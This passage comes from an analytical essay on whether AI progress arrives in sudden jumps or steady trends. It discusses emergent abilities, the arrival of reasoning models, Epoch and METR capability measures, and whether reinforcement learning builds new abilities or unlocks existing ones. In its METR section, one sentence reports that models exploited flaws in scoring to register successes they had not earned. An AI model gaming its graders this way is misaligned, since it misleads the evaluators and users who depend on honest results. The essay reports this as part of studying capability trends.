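Optical fibre, one of the cases the researcher set aside, is closer to the missing-piece argument. It improved through a series of new designs, most of which needed a single significant change. The fourth generation needed three changes to work at the same time, so it came later than the trend suggested, and progress was unusually fast when it did come. Parts that depend on each other can clearly delay a technology and then allow rapid progress, but in this case the progress brought fibre back to its old trend, not far above it.

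### How small gains can look like a jump

A measure can also jump when the underlying ability has improved only slightly. Suppose an AI agent has to complete a task of 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the task about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Its accuracy on each step has risen by only four percentage points, but most users would see an agent that used to fail and now usually works.

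| Reliability of each step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | almost never |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Each column rises steeply at a different point. The short task becomes fairly reliable before the medium one works at all, and the long task improves sharply only after the medium one is nearly solved. Scores on a benchmark that mixes tasks of many lengths will therefore tend to rise smoothly, even if models go from failing to succeeding at each task quite quickly.

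Whether performance on the 50-step task seems to jump also depends on how often people test models. If the error rate per step starts at 5% and halves every year, the success rate rises from 8% to 28%, then 53%, then 73%. Yearly tests would show this fast rise as it happened, but someone who tested only the first and last of these models would see a single jump of 65 percentage points.

The same arithmetic can magnify the effect of a real unlock. Suppose the model still makes a mistake on 5% of steps, but a new scaffold has it check its work, and it catches four out of five mistakes. That cuts the error rate to 1% and raises success on the task from 8% to 61% in a single release, with no change to the model. Real agents can often recover from errors, and their mistakes tend to come in clusters, so actual figures will differ. But a modest improvement in reliability can matter a lot to someone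 who needs the whole task done.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated a similar effect across model sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in the paper that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, which would make surprises a normal result of scaling.

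Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these surprises came from the choice of metric. A test of addition usually gives no credit unless every digit is right, so each digit is like a step in a task. When the researchers used measures that gave partial credit, performance improved gradually as models grew, according to Quanta Magazine.

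Scoring only whole answers can make gradual improvement look sudden. Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models of increasing size scored under 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, those scores would correspond to getting each digit right less than 22% of the time, then 43%, then 93%. Measured this way, the improvement is much more gradual, and the middle model is clearly learning to add. The largest model is still far better, however, and only it gets whole answers right often enough to be useful for work such as accounting.

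Some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions at different points in training. They measured whether a model chose the correct option and the probability it gave that option, which can rise gradually. Both measures began to improve only after the model's average error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

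Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found sharper breaks in much smaller skills. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each had ten versions that differed only in their random starting values. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied randomly between versions, and some small models never learned the skill. Larger models tended to learn it earlier.

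Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier words to use for the next prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. So the jumps were real changes inside the model, and most of the other parts each skill needed were already in place. This is a small example of a missing piece, but the skills are tiny, and a model learns many of them at different times. Together, these small jumps add up to a nearly smooth curve, which may be why a model's average error falls so predictably.

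*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. Researchers still can't say in general which changes in behaviour reflect a new mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains after researchers change the metric, the set of questions and the wording of the prompt, and if they can identify the mechanism responsible.

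The 50-step task would fail the first of these tests, because its jump disappears when one measures each step. A finer metric makes such a jump easier to predict, but the change in usefulness is just as large for the person who needs the task done.

### Horses and chess players

Andy Jones, who made the 2020 forecast about GPT-3, has since compared AI with the engines that replaced horses. Engines improved steadily for about two centuries, and for most of that time they posed little threat to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, the United States lost 90% of its horses. Jones concluded that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

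His other example is chess. The ratings of the best programs have risen by about 50 points a year for four decades. By his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. The standard rating formula implies a slower reversal, because a fall in expected score from 90% to 10% takes a change of about 760 rating points, or roughly 15 years at 50 points a year. Either way, computers went from losing most games against a grandmaster to winning most of them within one player's career, though AI Impacts found no large jump in their ratings.

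Both examples show that steady improvement can have abrupt consequences, but "abrupt" covers a wide range of speeds. Losing 90% of horses over 20 years means losing about 11% a year, which is sudden compared with two centuries of engineering but gave farmers and stable owners time to see what was happening. Counting horses instead of horsepower still measures a real event, but the speed of the decline is weak evidence of whether engines themselves ever improved suddenly. To predict the decline from the progress of engines, someone in 1900 would have needed to know how good and how cheap an engine had to be before people gave up their horses. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI for most kinds of work.

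## Whether reasoning models arrived as a jump or a trend

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, the first reasoning models most people could use. The full o1 followed in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

Reasoning models came from a surprisingly simple method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are easy to check. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer, according to an early 2025 essay by Epoch AI. Earlier, telling the original GPT-4 to think for longer had quickly brought diminishing returns, and adding a tree search like the ones in game-playing programs had helped only modestly. Under the new training, models learned to write long chains of thought without anyone showing them how, and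 longer chains gave better answers.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model before o1, solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while o1 solved 74%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader comparison by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scores below come from the data behind Epoch AI's September 2026 update.

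| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1–130.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |

The best models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year. The two DeepSeek models are the cleanest comparison, because they share a base model and were released less than four weeks apart. R1, the reasoning model, scored 6.6 points higher than the other, or about a year of progress at the old rate, although the intervals are wide enough that the gap could be 2 points or 12. R1 did not set a record, because o1 had scored higher a month earlier.

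### Smooth curves and small budgets

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute in one, and with the logarithm of test-time compute in the other. DeepSeek's paper also reported strong gains from longer training, which Epoch AI considered in line with the usual scaling laws.

People who expect steady progress can point to these curves, which show no threshold at which the model suddenly starts to reason. But the curves plot scores against compute, not time, so the same smooth curve is consistent with slow or fast progress. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a score, a company that takes a year over each increase will gain 5 points a year, and one that takes four months will gain 15.

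In early 2025, AI companies could still spend much more on reinforcement learning. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in an essay that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on it for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training one model. He expected much better results soon, as laboratories raised their reinforcement learning budgets by another few orders of magnitude, and partly for this reason he predicted faster AI progress in 2025.

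OpenAI said it had used roughly ten times as much training compute for o3's reasoning as for o1's. The index score rose by 4.4 points in the four months between their releases. Since September 2024, the record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added 4.4 points and nothing else helped, that pace would require more than three tenfold increases a year. A $1 million budget would pass $1 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two. The record has kept up its pace for nearly two years, so bigger reinforcement-learning budgets can't be the whole explanation. Better base models and better training problems probably contributed too.

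The small starting budgets still suggest that part of the speed-up was temporary. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued that laboratories were expanding their use of methods that are much more expensive to scale, but from very low baselines. A large company can go from $1 million to $100 million with one decision, but going from $1 billion to $100 billion takes years of construction. If Popst is right, progress should eventually return to something like its old rate, with models permanently ahead of the old trend. This level shift would be spread over several years, during which it would be hard to distinguish from a lasting change of slope.

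### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful test so far is the April 2026 report *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, in which Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. The measures were:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time;
- an index of mathematics, built from several sets of competition and research-level problems;
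- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

To compare models that had taken different tests, the mathematics index uses a formula from Epoch that gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. Fitting all the results at once gives an ability score for every model.

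The eight curves describe different kinds of progress. In the formulas, *y* is the measure and *t* is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A jump, a new pace, or both, when reasoning models appear |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | A new pace from a date that the data determine |
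| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Acceleration at a constant rate |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Acceleration that depends on the power *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A pace that keeps multiplying |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Growth that becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

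Epoch used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so for that measure a straight line already means exponential growth in the length of tasks.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how far it missed the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve predicted best.

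On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best across the three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and then a pace two to three times faster than that of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

The WeirdML result may reflect the test's design, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. But the exception still matters for the claim that reasoning models brought a sudden jump, because that claim predicts broad gains. The three measures on which progress sped up all lean towards programming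 and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. They also overlap in what they test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. A gradual acceleration that began before September 2024 and has continued since could therefore produce much the same data. Epoch also pointed out that "reasoning model" is an imprecise label, because developers started to use more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and long chains of thought over the same few months. The data can't show which of these caused the acceleration.

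Forecasters also can't use the winning curve to predict anything about reasoning models until several such models exist. In August 2024 they had only one line to extend, so the curve's success in the test doesn't mean they could have used it to predict the break.

### How large the step was

In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and the line for other models stood at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data back to December 2021, put the old rate at about 8 points a year, which would make the jump equal to seven months of progress.

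A nine-month lead is larger than we would expect from steady progress but smaller than we would expect from a sudden jump. The case for a jump is stronger three months later, when OpenAI released the full o1. The old trend line had reached 134.3 by then, and o1 was 8.4 points above it, a lead of nearly 16 months. Even the bottom of o1's interval is just over a year ahead. If a sudden release should bring at least a year of progress within months, o1 narrowly meets that standard on speed and size but is weaker on breadth.

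Ordinary models soon caught up with o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version scored 134.3, less than two points below it. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, passed it with 137.6. Some of these later ordinary models may have been trained on reasoning models' answers and so benefited indirectly from reasoning. The Epoch essay suggests that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, may have been one of them. If this was common, the line for ordinary models is too steep after September 2024, and the comparison understates the effect of reasoning.

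Most of the gain came from the faster pace after the initial jump. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 144. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those 18 points, or about a quarter. The rest built up over 21 months, during which anyone could see the new trend.

The date of the break is less certain than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's earlier analyses did not sort models into two groups. In them, Epoch found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. If progress did speed up in April, something other than reasoning models started it. But the earlier date may result from how the line was fitted, because a single line that can bend but not jump has to start rising early to reach the higher scores in time. The two lines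 from Epoch's later analysis, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, when no reasoning model existed.

### A smooth trend made of S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead propose that ordinary model improvement was running out by late 2024 and that reasoning took over soon enough to keep the overall trend going. They used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

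METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR runs a model about eight times on each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve much like the one in Epoch's mathematics index, using the logarithm of the human's time as the measure of difficulty. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. METR's original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

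Ge and colleagues split each horizon into two components:

Time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

The two γs are constants estimated from the data. Reasoning ability counts as zero for a model without reasoning training. Because the components multiply, the same improvement in reasoning adds more minutes to the tasks a stronger model can handle. If reasoning lets models handle tasks five times as long, a model that could handle 4-minute tasks can now handle 20-minute ones, and a model that could handle 20-minute tasks can now handle 100-minute ones.

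In the main version, each component follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises fastest at a midpoint called the inflection and then levels off. The fitted curve for base ability reached its inflection on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. The curve for reasoning was projected to reach its inflection on 6 June 2026. This forecast agrees with METR's exponential forecast until about July 2026, after which METR's keeps rising and this one flattens.

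Ge and colleagues also showed mathematically why the two are so hard to tell apart beforehand. A product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially before the first inflection. Between the first and the last, its exponential growth rate falls gradually, because each new component makes up for part of the slowdown in the one before. After the last, it levels off. A trend that looks like one continuous process can therefore consist of separate inventions, each of which brings rapid progress for a while and then stops helping.

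If Ge and colleagues are right, the trend stayed smooth only because a large advance, reasoning, arrived as the earlier source of progress was fading. In that case, the smooth trend is not evidence that progress comes from many small gains, and extending it means predicting that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive in time to sustain it.

The evidence for Ge and colleagues' model is thin. It has six adjustable parameters to fit the horizons of 15 AI models, while METR's line has two. Its average squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's line and 27 for a single S-curve. But these figures measure errors in the horizon itself, so a miss on the newest AI models, with horizons of hours, counts far more than a miss on GPT-2. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives old and new models similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't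 fair. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, because there were too few AI models to hold any back. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they left open whether another breakthrough would come.

The equations imply a strict limit that the paper does not emphasise. An S-curve is at half its final height at its inflection point, so it can at most double from there. If the estimates are right, both components had passed that point by 6 June 2026, and the horizon could never exceed four times its level on that day. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would pass that limit by February 2027.

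### The data to late 2026

METR's measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This change in the test raised the estimated annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The latest models failed few tasks even in the new set, and by February METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. Once a model completes almost every task in a test, the results would not clearly show a jump or a plateau.

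Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tracks these figures, put the doubling time at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a range of 104 to 158. It listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 12 hours, after METR corrected an earlier figure of 14.5. Several newer models had no published horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

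The doubling time seems less affected by most of these problems than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

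Equal steps on METR's scale may also require unequal improvements in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. If so, ability is improving at an accelerating rate even where METR's chart shows a straight line. The recent gains would then be more impressive, but the dates of any breaks in the trend would depend on the choice of scale.

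Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch's caveat that the acceleration may be concentrated in work that a computer can check.

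The record on Epoch's index fell below its trend line for part of the year, then rose above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and none of the models in Epoch's data released over the next two months beat it. By mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line, which could have been mistaken for the plateau that Ge and colleagues had predicted for around that time. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line for that week was at 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of the expected range. It came about five months earlier than expected even at the faster pace.

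So far these results favour continued growth over the plateau. But they cover only five months after the supposed inflection, and the limit implied by Ge and colleagues' equations leaves room for some of that growth. A steady trend can also look uneven over a few months. From June to November the record rose by about 11 points, most of what the trend predicts for a year, but it didn't rise at all in the first two months.

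Google DeepMind uses its own index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of that work in October. The technology site Decrypt reported that the index had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The steady rise is consistent with Epoch's finding of a break in 2024, because Epoch's line has also been roughly straight since then, but it is evidence against a further acceleration.

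Other reports from the same autumn suggest otherwise. The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to conflict with the October report, unless the effect was recent or the two used different standards. METR studied another laboratory in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted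 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, progress has sped up a second time, through many uses of AI in research rather than any single technique.

### A jump that somebody saw coming

Believers in steady progress can describe reasoning models as a series of poor versions followed by better ones, which is the pattern Christiano expects. People had already used chain-of-thought prompting for years. OpenAI's o1-preview was only a little better than the best ordinary models, o1 improved on it three months later, and o3 improved on o1. The Epoch essay described reasoning models as "continuous with prior innovations" and as part of a longer trend in which AI gradually takes on new tasks.

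The same months can also be read as a sudden jump, caused by the removal of a bottleneck. Models already had broad knowledge, but nobody could get them to use a long chain of thought productively until a simple recipe worked. DeepSeek, which was four months behind OpenAI, could apply that recipe to a finished base model for about $1 million and gain a year of progress, so the obstacle had not been money or chips. Anyone who extended the trend of August 2024 would have underestimated the models of that December by more than a year.

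The steady and sudden accounts are both partly right. There was a modest jump, but the change in the rate of progress had about three times as much effect over the following 21 months. Neither account predicted that combination, though it matches the pattern Grace found in older technologies, where sharp changes in the rate of progress usually came with jumps.

Aschenbrenner's essay described this unlock in June 2024, three months before o1-preview, but a predicted event can still be a jump. The definitions of a jump compare a new result with the earlier trend, and that trend is the same whether or not anyone expects it to break. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, was centuries ahead of the trend for ships, although people who followed aeroplanes could foresee it. A foreseen jump therefore still counts as evidence that one missing piece can hold back a good deal of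 ability.

The arrival of reasoning models is weaker evidence that such jumps come without warning. If people can identify the next bottleneck, they can test for it and prepare. How reassuring this is depends on where Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, got the idea. If the warning came from people who had already seen the method work, it was available mainly to those close to the laboratories. Reasoning from public information has a poorer record, since Jones correctly identified unused money and chips in 2020 but expected companies to use them far sooner than they did.

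One successful forecast also proves little about how predictable unlocks are in general. Aschenbrenner named three changes, including longer thinking, and gave no date for any of them. He would have seemed just as farsighted if a different one had come first.

His forecast of longer thinking was still largely right about the mechanism, since DeepSeek made R1 by applying a little reinforcement learning to an existing base model.

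He also predicted the size of the gain fairly well, but not its speed. He expected about 3 orders of magnitude, or three years of progress at his trend rate. By June 2026, reasoning models were 18 points above the old trend on Epoch's index, or about 2.8 years of progress at the old pace. The match is partly luck, because index points and orders of magnitude are different units, and longer thinking was not the only cause of the faster pace. The gain also took 21 months to build up, starting from only about nine months' worth of progress at the old pace.

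METR's figures suggest the same pace. With a doubling time of 129 days, time horizon grows tenfold in about 14 months. A tenfold increase is one of Aschenbrenner's four stages from minutes of thinking to months, so the whole sequence would take more than four and a half years. METR measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can usefully think, but the two should rise together if longer thinking is what makes longer tasks possible. This pace is much closer to a steeper trend than to the "insane jump in capability" he described, and it would put months-long projects in about 2028, after the date by which he expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's work.

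## Whether training unlocked abilities or built them

DeepSeek's R1 gained about a year of progress from roughly $1 million of reinforcement learning on a finished base model. Perhaps the base model could already do most of what R1 does, and training only made it do so reliably. If so, gains can come quickly, but they stop once reinforcement learning has brought out the abilities the base model already has. Or perhaps training built abilities that the base model lacked. Gains may then have no such limit, but they depend on the computing power, suitable tasks and time that developers can supply.

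To tell whether training unlocked an ability or built it, researchers need the same model before and after training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading companies' best models and probably had far less reinforcement learning.

### Counting tries

A single score can't settle the question. If a model's score on a test rises from 30% to 60%, it may be solving new problems, or it may be solving the same ones more often. Researchers therefore let the model try each problem many times. They call the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds pass@*k*. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

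pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, is about 99%. Now suppose training raises the chance per try to 60%. Anyone who asks only once sees a large improvement, but pass@256 barely changes because the base model could already solve the problem.

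| Chance per try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 4,096 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 98% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 4% |

A problem in the bottom row would look impossible in most experiments, although the model's chance of solving it isn't zero.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning unlocks existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On one test, a base model with 32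 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. The pattern was much the same for programming and for mathematics problems with images, although the starting models in those comparisons had already had some fine-tuning.

Training seemed to improve the models' average accuracy but narrow the range of problems they could solve. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. This is likely because the model increasingly repeats approaches that earned rewards and stops trying others that occasionally worked.

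*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when researchers gave it 64 tries at each. Its average success rate was 23.5% per try, so it could already solve these problems some of the time. Longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning, but a much larger gain came from putting answers in the expected format.

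If a model already has an ability, it might be possible to bring it out without further training. A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it can write many different answers to one question. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled those answers. Their method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which favours the answers that were already most likely. If a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and six others 10% each, the first ends up with about 98% and each of the others with about 0.4%.

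Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method uses an approximation. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program tends to keep the new version if the base model assigns it a higher probability. The rewriting and comparison happen ten times for each new stretch of text.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sampling method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, it did slightly better than the trained model. It needed about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

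The headline comparison overstates the method's power. Low temperature, a standard setting that makes a model favour likelier tokens at each step, had already raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%. The new method closed about 60% of the remaining gap to reinforcement learning.

The sampling method also can't help when the most likely answer is wrong. If the right answer in the example above were one of the six less likely ones, its probability would fall from 10% to 0.4%. This may partly explain why the method did badly on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 120 problems from the AIME competition. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%, while the sampling method brought no consistent gain. With the sampling method, long answers also broke down more often, and 22% ended without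 a final answer, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling.

### Knowing what to do and when

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out where the rest of the gain came from. They had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

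This is weaker evidence for release than it seems. The base model wrote 96% of the text and so could carry out nearly all of the steps, but the average answer was 6,217 tokens long, so the other 4% is about 250 choices. When the researchers used the base model's own preferred tokens at the points of disagreement, with the same opening word, they recovered only about half of the gain. The trained model's choices were better, and it must have learned to make them.

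Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar conclusion by altering the base model's internal activity. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each trained model, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's activity that made it take such a step. As the base model wrote, they used the trained model only to choose which change to apply and when. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on mathematics tests, although they altered only 5–12% of tokens.

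The same procedure recovered just 11% for four other models. These had been trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many tries both had. So a model can learn new ways to reason after pre-training, but in these cases it learned them from a stronger model. Distillation can spread an advance quickly to smaller models, but only after someone has trained the stronger model.

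*Spurious Rewards* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning can help even when the rewards are noisy or spurious, according to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Karan and Du note that the *Spurious Rewards* experiments included random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement from them must come from something the model already had. A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence of a new ability, though this doesn't rule out that accurate rewards teach the model something more.

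### Longer training and harder problems

Most of these training runs were short, and longer ones might give a model abilities its base model lacked. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for far longer than usual. *ProRL* reported that the model learned to solve puzzles on which the starting model did badly.

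Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, checked the released models question by question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model succeeded on 96% of single tries and the starting model on 12%. With 2,048 tries, both reached 100%, so training had made the model more reliable at puzzles it could already solve. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries, which looks more like new ability.

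Those puzzles were exceptions. Of about 3,400 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The starting model was already a reasoning model, distilled from R1, so it may have made some of the easier gains before the experiment began.

The formula for pass@*k* also helps explain why training stalls. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, training has nothing to reinforce. When the model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each try, a group of 16 answers includes at least one success only about 8% of the time, compared with about 92% for a group of 512.

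In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model whose progress had stopped after about 3,000 training steps and raised the number of answers sampled per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again. The researchers concluded that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from the training method. But getting past this limit took 32 times as many answers per problem, which is what one would expect if building new ability requires more compute.

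*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of progress in one run of a much larger experiment, which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model. At first, pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems it previously couldn't solve in about a thousand tries. Then pass@1024 levelled off, while single-try accuracy kept climbing. The larger base model also scored much higher in fewer steps, reaching 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter version reached 72% after 5,200.

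Tang and colleagues describe what the base model learned in pre-training as a rigid upper bound on what later training can achieve. Their results don't establish this, because a plateau in one run may come from the training method, as it did for Liu and colleagues. But if the limit rises with each larger base model, even training that only unlocks abilities will have new ones to unlock each time.

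### Starting from zero

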